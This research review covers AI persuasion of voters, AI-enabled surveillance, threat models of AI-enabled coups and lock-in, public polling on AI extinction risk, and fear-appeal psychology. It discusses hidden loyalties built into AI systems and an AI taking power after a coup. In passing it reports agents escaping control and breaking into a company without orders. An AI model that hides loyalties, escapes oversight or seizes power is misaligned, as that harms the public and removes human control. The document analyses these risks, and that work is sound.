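*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters in real elections. According to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. The conversations shifted candidate preferences more than video advertisements usually do. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that they worked particularly well on people who supported the candidate the AI argued against, and that about a third of the shift remained weeks later. But Nature Asia (2025) points out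 that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a real campaign might get different results.

Human campaigners change minds too, so a fair test of AI persuasion has to compare it with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in four experiments with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The study's human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

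| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write at a human's length and speed, with replies of about 55 words after a minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words immediately. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume, which is hard for a human typist to match but might count for less in a spoken conversation.

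AI also persuaded participants to donate more money. They could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

These effects mostly faded. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. AI's remaining effect is small but still notable, since it lasted months after a single chat of about 14 minutes.

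### Would voters choose to have the conversation?

A persuasive AI conversation can only have an effect if people take part in it. Participants in the 2025 experiments could stop after two rounds and still be paid, but they continued for seven on average, which suggests that they found the conversation interesting. However, they had already signed up for a paid survey, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues acknowledged that most people might not put up with a long, fact-filled political argument in ordinary life. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues added in their 2026 study that the number of people who see a message usually varies much more than its persuasiveness.

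Suppose a campaign got 2 percent of the electorate to talk to its chatbot, and each person's opinion moved by 12.9 points. The electorate's average opinion would move by about a quarter of a point that day, and the shift would shrink to 0.04 points once the effect per person fell to 1.9. The 2 percent is hypothetical, and the points measure agreement rather than votes. An effect of this size could matter only in a very close election, and an opponent with an equally good chatbot might cancel it out.

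The objection is weaker for chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week, sometimes about politics. A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot could tilt its answers without recruiting anyone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that the suppliers of such systems could gain power, since they decide which positions their models will argue for. The experiments measured the effect of one or a few conversations, so they cannot show what years of slightly tilted answers would do. One side's control over the tools everyone uses is probably a greater danger to a political system than a campaign with an unusually eloquent chatbot.

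### Surveillance and censorship without enough staff

A government can also stay in power by finding its opponents early and preventing others from hearing them. In the past, a shortage of staff limited this. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly twice as many informers for a population of 16 million, and could still follow only some people closely. If a country's 50 million adults each spent ten minutes a day on calls and messages, its government would need more than a million full-time employees to listen to and read all of it.

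Computers long ago made it possible to collect communications in bulk, and language models now make it possible to analyze much more of what is collected. A model can transcribe a call, summarize it, and flag it if the speakers seem to be planning a protest. It can also judge a post by its meaning, so people can't get past the censor just by avoiding forbidden words. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, note that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labor would let them use those powers fully without passing a new law.

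Such a system could flag far more innocent people than dissidents. Suppose that 5,000 of a country's 50 million adults are organizing against the government, and that the system finds all of them but also flags 1 percent of everyone else. About 500,000 innocent people would then be on its list, making up 99 percent of the total. This would be a serious problem for a police force that had to prove its cases in court, but it would matter much less to a regime that wanted people to be afraid, since citizens who know that a machine reads everything may censor themselves.

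Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, imagines surveillance of this kind spreading through democracies as well as dictatorships by 2040. The real cases in her paper are narrower. In Greece, someone hacked the phones of opposition politicians, and Poland used the Pegasus spyware against civil society groups. These cases show that political opponents can be spied on even in a democracy. But people who use spyware choose their targets one at a time and do not need AI to do it, so the cases are weak evidence about what would happen if a government could read everyone's messages. Even with a list of suspects, a ruler would need police willing to arrest them.

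### Taking power without soldiers and officials

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that AI could remove the possibility of refusal. Their argument has five premises:

1. Anyone who wants to take or keep power has needed the cooperation of many other people, who can refuse.
2. AI will become able to do these people's work, including fighting.
3. Armies, governments and AI companies will let it do much of that work.
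4. A few people will be able to make these systems serve them personally, or keep the most powerful ones for themselves.
5. At least one of these people will use that position to seize power.

If all five hold, a small group or even one person could overthrow the government of an established democracy.

History offers good evidence that people need others' cooperation to take and hold power. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, and soldiers have often refused to join coups. Yet some coups have needed very few people. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A plotter might therefore need to automate only part of an army. But small coups work when everyone else stands aside, and the human soldiers of a long-established democracy might not do so.

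The argument depends most on the premise that AI systems will surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that robots will be able to replace soldiers. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues described these abilities as far beyond existing AI but plausible within five or ten years, and acknowledged wide disagreement about the date. Someone who doesn't expect such machines until 2100 could accept the rest of the argument but see little urgency in it.

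Generals might resist handing over their armies' weapons to AI, because they are cautious and have their own reasons not to give a president a force that obeys only the president. Davidson and colleagues reply that competition between countries will push armies to automate, and that a war could make them rush. They also describe a route that bypasses the army, in which a company with a large lead in AI comes to dominate industry and then uses its factories to make drones. The company's rise would be visible for years, though, and they concede that a company boss who tried to build an army in secret would be less likely to succeed.

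A few people could gain control of AI systems in several ways. A president might openly insist that military AI obey presidential orders, and its designers might never settle what it should do when those orders are illegal. A company's chief executive might secretly build personal loyalty into the company's AI, and each generation would then pass that loyalty on to the next one it helped design. Or a handful of people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to hack everyone else's.

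Davidson and colleagues concede the most on these possibilities. Testers might find a hidden loyalty by trying a system on huge numbers of inputs, studying its internal activity or inspecting its training data. The number of leading developers might also grow, as it did after 2020, and rivals with similar systems could keep each other in check. But Davidson and colleagues think the forces pushing toward concentration are stronger, mainly because costs are rising and AI might speed up its own development, which would turn a lead of a few months into a huge one.

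They say the most plausible culprits would begin with more modest aims than seizing control, and that elected leaders in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland have already weakened the checks on their own power without advanced AI. They make no claim about how many powerful people would try to seize control.

The plotter would also have to trust the AI to obey. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for a disobedient AI to take power, because no loyal humans would be left to control it. Davidson and colleagues accept that the coup might succeed only until the AI took over. This risk might deter careful plotters, but anyone who ignored it would be more dangerous, because their coup could end with the AI in power.

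Davidson and colleagues believe countermeasures could make the risk very low. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure nobody commands enough of it to stage a coup. Independent experts could audit models for hidden loyalties.

### When a dictatorship cannot end

Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, allies defect, crowds and strikes make the country ungovernable, or a foreign power intervenes. AI might weaken most of these threats. A ruler could replace even close allies with machines, and a general strike would achieve little in an economy that ran without workers. AI systems might also keep enforcing the ruler's aims after the ruler dies. Researchers use the term "lock-in" for a set of rulers, values or institutions becoming so secure that nobody can ever change it.

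Foreign powers are the hardest threat for the plotters to remove. Davidson and colleagues accept that other countries could prevent lock-in if the plotters controlled only one state, unless treaties against interference were also locked in. A coup would be more serious in the country with the most advanced AI, because that country might then dominate the rest of the world.

Nobody can test the claim that AI could make a tyranny permanent. AI systems would have to apply a dead ruler's wishes to circumstances the ruler never imagined, for centuries, without a serious fault. Every past attempt at a lasting tyranny had to rely on human successors, so history is poor evidence for or against the claim.

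The political risk is hard to frame because a coup could kill few people and still be existential if nobody could ever undo it. A warning about extinction leaves out such a coup. Calling it a disaster that humanity would survive is accurate about the deaths but doesn't convey that the coup could be permanent. A warning about present harms might cover biased policing or fake videos of candidates without suggesting that people could permanently lose the power to vote out a government.

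The usual remedies for misuse are also poorly suited to preventing coups. Developers restrict their most dangerous models to a few trusted users to stop terrorists and criminals. Davidson and colleagues list exclusive access as one of the main causes of coup risk, and recommend sharing powerful systems among several independent institutions. Restricting access and sharing it in this way are compatible if those institutions are secure, but "keep this away from bad people" is a poor summary of the reason for sharing. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, who are also the people the public would expect to act on a warning.

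### One sudden event or a slow accumulation

Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe a single turning point, such as a superintelligent system escaping control. Kasirzadeh calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up and interact, eroding society's resilience until one more shock causes a permanent collapse. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where no single emission does much damage.

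Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040. AI has filled public life with convincing fakes, put many people out of work and made surveillance routine, while household devices have become easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

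The idea is useful because it helps explain how harms combine, which a list of separate dangers does not. Distrust, for example, could make a blackout much harder to manage. But Kasirzadeh's example does not establish the hypothesis. She says that a modest shock could bring down a sufficiently weakened society, but the shock in her example is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents. That would be a disaster even in a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the years of decline before it.

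She also considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, pointing to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This example supports the claim that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that recovery would be impossible, since most of those economies recovered within a few years. In the scenario, she never explains what would stop the survivors from rebuilding. Kasirzadeh does say that researchers should use simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

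Lock-in could explain how gradual harms become permanent. A government could use AI to monitor its opponents, then to replace the officials who object, and finally to replace its soldiers. Voters or courts could reverse each step at first, but eventually nobody outside the ruling group would be able to, even if no single day looked like a coup. This could happen only if AI can replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs, which is the same demanding assumption that Davidson and colleagues make.

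The distinction is therefore more useful for describing how a catastrophe might unfold than for sorting catastrophes into two kinds, but it still matters for prevention. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI to guard against decisive risks. For accumulative risks, she recommends many separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. She also notes that only some social harms could have existential consequences. Anyone who warns that a present harm could end in permanent catastrophe therefore has to explain the steps from one to the other.

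## What do people already believe about AI and disaster?

Most Americans already accept that AI could cause a disaster, but few rank it among the issues that matter most to them. The share who expect AI to end humanity ranges from about a quarter to more than half, depending largely on how the pollster asks.

Several polling firms surveyed people about AI in September 2026, when warnings about it were widely reported, so respondents had recently heard a lot about the danger. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger had put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10 percent. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69 percent of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20 had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

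In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned). Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* reports that the poll surveyed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27.

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico on September 13–15 about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent called this almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent saw a moderate one.

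The same poll can produce a larger or smaller headline figure depending on which answers are counted. Quinnipiac's 73 percent falls to 38 percent if only the very concerned are counted, and Public First's 63 percent falls to 37 percent without the people who chose "moderate".

### How the wording makes the number

Polls that ask whether extinction is likely, or how AI compares with other dangers, mostly get lower figures. In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, 53 percent of 1,770 adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and 27 percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll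 of October 9–13, 2026, 33 percent saw a "high risk" of extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens which things on a list were "the most likely to cause human extinction" and let them choose up to three. Nuclear war came first with 55 percent, and 16 percent chose AI. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, allowed only one choice in an April 2023 poll of 2,444 Americans, and 4 percent chose AI.

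| What people were agreeing to | Poll | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | 73% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | 63% |
| AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | 53% |
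| There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 2,545 adults (half of them for some questions) | 33% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 voters | 27% |
| AI is one of the three most likely causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 1,128 citizens | 16% |
| AI is the single most likely cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | 4% |

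These answers are more consistent than they seem. Suppose someone thinks there is a 15 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, which would fit Hubinger's estimate. That person would probably be very concerned, and might call the risk moderate or significant. But they would have to say no if asked whether extinction was likely. Whether they picked AI from a list would depend on what they thought about nuclear war. So a person with this belief can be in Quinnipiac's majority and outside The Argument's 27 percent.

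People's answers also depend on the time frame they are given. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 9 percent of respondents thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50 years. A YouGov poll from about the same time set no deadline, and 44 percent of respondents called extinction from AI somewhat or very likely. Some of them may have been thinking of the distant future.

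"Concerned" is even vaguer. As Rethink Priorities pointed out, it could describe how probable people think extinction is, how bad they think it would be, or how anxious they feel. Answers also depend on the wording of the rest of the question. In March 2026, 41 percent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Anyone worried that AI will do this should also be worried that some technology will. But when Quinnipiac named AI and asked only whether it *could* threaten survival, the figure was 73 percent.

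Asking people to choose from a list of causes can even change which party looks more worried about AI. In August 2025, 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats picked AI from a list as a likely cause of extinction. When Ipsos asked about AI alone in October 2026, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Fourteen months of news may explain some of the reversal, but the list also explains some of it, because 56 percent of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans. Republicans were also slightly more likely to choose AI in Rethink Priorities' single-choice question, by 6 percent to 3.

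Some people probably improvise their answers to polls about AI risk. Rethink Priorities warned that questions on such an unfamiliar topic may produce "pseudo-opinions", which people form because a pollster has asked for them. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 40 percent of citizens said they understood the issues surrounding AI little or not at all. People who agree with a warning in a poll may therefore be unable to explain it.

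### What has changed since 2023

Differences in questions and samples are much more likely than swings in public opinion to explain the gaps between these polls. The share of respondents who believed AI will probably end humanity was 53 percent in October 2025, 27 percent in June 2026 and 63 percent in September 2026.

The same thing happens with milder questions. In a Fox News poll in January 2026, 59 percent thought AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in May. A later poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, found 64 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), published on October 8. Read as a trend, these results would mean that concern fell over the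 summer, even though OpenAI's agents broke into another company during those months.

Comparing one pollster's results on the same question over time is safer. The closest match on extinction is from YouGov, which found 44 percent in spring 2023 and 53 percent in October 2025. That looks like a real rise, although the later poll asked about AI "destroying humanity", which some people may take to mean something short of killing everyone.

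Polls that repeat questions about ordinary harms give firmer evidence. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62 to 75 percent. The Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reports growing concern in this age group.

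These measures changed little after the warnings of September 2026. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August, but the poll's margin of error was 3 points. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

That 53 percent looks very different from 2023, when Rethink Priorities found that 48 percent expected more good than harm and 31 percent expected more harm than good. But a few months earlier, a Monmouth University poll had found only 9 percent expecting more good than harm. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people think of hostile machines. The public has probably become more pessimistic since 2023, but the early polls differed too much to show by how much.

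### Which disasters people fear

In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the same pattern in a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on September 16–18. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others.

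Misuse kept this lead while the news was about agents that had escaped control, which suggests that the lead is fairly stable, though it may have been larger a year earlier. Quinnipiac also made people choose between the two, so the 33 percent leaves out everyone who fears both but fears misuse more.

A warning about misuse therefore starts with a larger sympathetic audience, though that audience may not have catastrophic misuse in mind. Quinnipiac's question would cover an engineered pandemic, but a respondent could just as well have been thinking of scams or fake videos.

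*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 396 registered voters and 118 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Each person read 18 scenarios, including job losses, a terrorist attack with a biological weapon made using AI, and human extinction. They used sliders to rate each scenario's likelihood "in the next decade or two" from 0 to 100 percent and its impact from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

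Voters rated the risks, including misuse and existential disasters, as more likely and more damaging than the experts did. The gap was especially wide on how much damage misuse, such as terrorist attacks, would do. But the two groups ranked the risks similarly. Both thought extinction and the collapse of civilization were much less likely than economic disruption or lost privacy, but would be much more damaging.

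Voters who thought AI cyberattacks would be very damaging also tended to think the same of a financial meltdown, though experts treated the two risks as separate. A warning about cyberattacks might therefore reach people through their worries about money, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not test any messages.

Both samples were weak. Only 120 of the 8,000 invited experts agreed to take part, and they may have been unusually worried or unusually relaxed. After adjustment to resemble the electorate, the voter sample carried about as much information as a random sample of 140 people. The experts' ratings are also three years old, so they predate AI agents carrying out most of a real spying campaign and breaking into a company without orders.

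The public still ranks the risks in the same order. In the October 2026 Ipsos poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent of many jobs disappearing, 62 percent of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54 percent of greater inequality. Extinction came last at 33 percent. The hacking question didn't specify whether a person would be directing the AI, so we can't tell whether respondents had misuse or loss of control in mind.

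Many people also fear that AI will harm politics. When Chapman University surveyed 1,221 adults on April 7–21, 2026, 51.9 percent were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, slightly more than the 49.7 percent who feared harm to the economy. Both figures come from Gazzetta.gr's Greek report on the survey, *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Most people who fear for the political process are probably thinking of fake videos and manipulated elections rather than a coup by machines, but they would need less persuading than most that AI can threaten a political system.

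Many people are concerned about both control of AI and its present harms. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

### Slower development, and little trust in anyone

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down, but how many want them to stop depends on what other answers a poll offers. In Public First's poll, which offered essentially two options, 48 percent said AI was good enough and companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue because of the benefits. In Quinnipiac's poll, which offered four, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Some of Public First's support for a pause presumably came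 from people who would have chosen a slowdown if offered one. CBS News found that very few wanted to stop AI completely.

Support for a pause was already high in 2023. Rethink Priorities found 51 percent in favor and 25 percent against, while YouGov found 58 to 61 percent in favor. Rethink Priorities thought its figure might be lower because it had told people that some technology leaders opposed the pause, but YouGov also mentioned opposition in one version of its question and still found 60 percent in favor. Public First's 48 percent does not suggest that support has grown.

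Most people in the CBS News poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, even though they wanted it to slow down. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73 percent said safe and responsible development was more important, compared with 23 percent for staying ahead of the rest of the world. Questions that force a trade-off like this are better evidence of what people would accept in practice. Quinnipiac asked about a more limited trade-off and found that 86 percent support independent safety standards even if these slow development. But its question didn't mention a specific law or any drawback besides delay, so a real bill would probably have less support.

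Few people trust AI companies to set the pace themselves. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45 percent had no trust at all in the leaders of these companies and 29 percent had not much, while only 3 percent had a lot. But people can distrust these leaders and still think their warnings are sincere. About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction really believed it, while 26 percent thought they were marketing their products.

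People don't have much faith in politicians either. Two-thirds of respondents to the Ipsos poll in October said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, but 49 percent trusted neither party to handle it. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2023 survey, more than half of the voters wanted international bodies to manage the risks, and about a quarter wanted companies to.

### Concern without priority

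In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

These figures imply that only about 2 percent of voters both thought extinction likely and named AI as one of their top two issues. Roughly 7 percent of the voters who thought extinction likely made AI a priority, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. Because the published numbers are rounded, the true gap could be a few points wider or zero. Even so, expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had very little to do with treating it as an urgent political issue. Most of the voters who named AI did not think extinction was likely, and presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

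Other surveys also place AI low among people's concerns. In an April 2026 survey reported by Gizmodo, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other. The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that works on public awareness of AI, found the same low ranking in five countries in June 2025. When Rethink Priorities asked in 2023 how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, 72 percent said only a little or not at all. Expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted worry better than believing in extinction from AI did.

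Chapman's survey appears to show the opposite, since AI harming the political process ranked third among the fears it measured, behind corrupt officials and world war. But the survey did not make people choose between their fears, so the radio correspondent David Brancaccio read too much into the ranking when he suggested treating it as a list of priorities in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Chapman also asked specifically about AI for the first time in 2026, so AI's first appearance in the top ten is not evidence that fear of it has grown.

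One reason for the gap may be that people's own experience of AI is fairly good. In the October Ipsos poll, 57 percent said AI was bad for society, but only 49 percent said it was bad for them personally. Jain argues that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move very quickly. He compares this to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning it was unpopular, but not how badly doing so would hurt Republicans.

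Public concern about AI may begin with data centers. Two-thirds of Americans in the Ipsos poll opposed building more of them, and 72 percent opposed one in their own community. In a poll that RealClearPolling reported in February, more people named higher electricity bills than job losses as their biggest concern about AI.

The surveys that ranked AI against other issues were all conducted before the warnings of September 2026, so AI may rank higher now. If it doesn't, a campaign that only convinces more people that AI could kill everyone would spread a belief that tens of millions already hold and that has so far led few of them to rank AI as their top issue.

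## How do people respond to frightening messages about extreme risks?

Long before anyone polled the public about AI, psychologists found gaps between people's beliefs about a danger and their concern about it. People judge a danger partly by how it makes them feel and how easily it comes to mind, so their concern doesn't rise in proportion to the number of lives at stake. Frightening messages persuade people on average, but they work better when they also describe a response that would help.

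### What makes a risk feel large

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarized studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, including handguns, pesticides and nuclear power, on qualities such as how new and how controllable they seemed. Two factors explained most of the differences. The first, "dread", was high for hazards that people saw as uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic and unfair to those who bear the risk. The second, unfamiliarity, was high for hazards that were new, hard to observe and poorly understood.

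The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they tended to think it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed the number of deaths per year more closely than the public's did. In one comparison of 30 hazards, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first for risk, while experts ranked it 20th.

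The hazards Slovic studied did not include AI, but a catastrophe caused by AI would presumably score high on both factors. An engineered pandemic that most people survived presumably would too, so a message can arouse dread without describing extinction. Chatbots that help with homework are familiar, and people choose to use them, which may be why someone can dread AI in general and still feel comfortable with the AI they know.

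People also judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability* (1973), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people thought most of them were more common as the first, since it is easier to think of words that start with a given letter. The same habit makes a danger seem more likely after a memorable case. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, cite the argument that this habit leads people to neglect new kinds of risk and major catastrophes, which are too rare to have left many examples.

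People's concern also grows more slowly than the death toll. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The grant was the same size, but people wanted it to save eleven times as many lives when the disease killed more people. A warning of eight billion deaths will therefore not cause 8,000 times as much concern as a warning of one million.

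Comparing human extinction with a smaller disaster can partly change how people judge the risk. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20 percent, but it fell to 9.5 percent among people who had first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million. The comparison had no detectable effect on how people would divide resources between preventing extinction and addressing current problems such as healthcare.

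### Does extinction seem uniquely bad?

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess that most people would not treat extinction as far worse than near-extinction. They surveyed 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, as most did, then said whether the first or the second difference was greater. Choosing the second meant they saw extinction as uniquely bad.

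The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the question.

| Version | What participants read | Extinction uniquely bad (Britain) | Extinction uniquely bad (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 80 or 100 percent of people die | 23% | 19% |
| Animals | 80 or 100 percent of zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilization | 80 or 100 percent of people become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
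| Long-term consequences | The control version, plus a reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | As long as some people survive, humanity goes on to a very long and much happier future | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the control version were statistically significant except the one for sterilization among Americans. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the victims, who are almost as numerous in a near-extinction, and tend to neglect the future that extinction would prevent.

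The reminder about long-term consequences may have given some participants new information, as well as directing their attention. Participants who read the control version weren't told that humanity could recover from losing 80 percent of its population, and anyone who assumed that it couldn't had good reason to see less difference between the two catastrophes. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans did not see extinction as uniquely bad.

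People who work on extinction risk may be poor judges of how the public will interpret a warning about it. Schubert and colleagues also recruited people whose most important cause was reducing existential risk. In the control version, 24 of 28 (86 percent) saw extinction as uniquely bad. Most other people take "AI could kill everyone" to be mainly about the deaths of people now alive, and they find "AI could kill most of us" almost as bad. Someone who thinks the main reason to prevent extinction is the loss of humanity's future therefore has to state that reason explicitly.

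The way a question is asked also affects how much priority people give to preventing extinction. Coleman and colleagues found that 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when other participants ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

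People don't seem to give these answers because they think extinction is extremely unlikely. The median American in one survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, close to the 6 percent that Coleman and colleagues cite from a survey of 80 specialists. But the median American said the chance would have to be 30 percent for preventing extinction to be the top priority. In China the figures were 15 and 40 percent.

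A short course in expected value (the probability of an outcome multiplied by its importance) left people's priorities unchanged and lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 percent. These studies asked about extinction from any cause, and the latest dates from March 2024, so they can't show whether two more years of AI news have changed people's priorities.

### How a fear appeal is supposed to work

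A fear appeal describes a threat to persuade people to act on it. Psychologists have long worried that too much fear makes these appeals less effective. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high school students one of three talks on tooth decay, and the most frightening one changed their habits the least. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes three reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified: people may stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker, or avoid the subject by forgetting the message or playing down the threat.

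Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, tries to explain when fear leads to action and when it leads to avoidance. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a report on a trial of messages about alcohol, calls it one of the most widely applied theories of fear appeals. The model has four steps:

1. The listener appraises the threat by asking how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* calls these two parts severity and susceptibility. If the threat seems minor or remote, the listener ignores the message.
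2. If the threat seems serious and personal, the listener becomes afraid and appraises efficacy, by asking whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.
3. If efficacy seems high, the listener tries to control the danger, usually by following the advice.
4. If efficacy seems low, the listener tries to control the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or getting angry at the speaker.

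According to the model, making a threat more frightening can therefore either increase or decrease action, depending on whether people see a way out.

A message that warns only that AI could kill everyone tells people the threat is severe, but not whether they can do anything effective about it. Adding that a licensing law would reduce the risk gives them a response that might work. Adding that their senator will vote on the law next month, and that calls from voters affect such votes, gives them something they can do.

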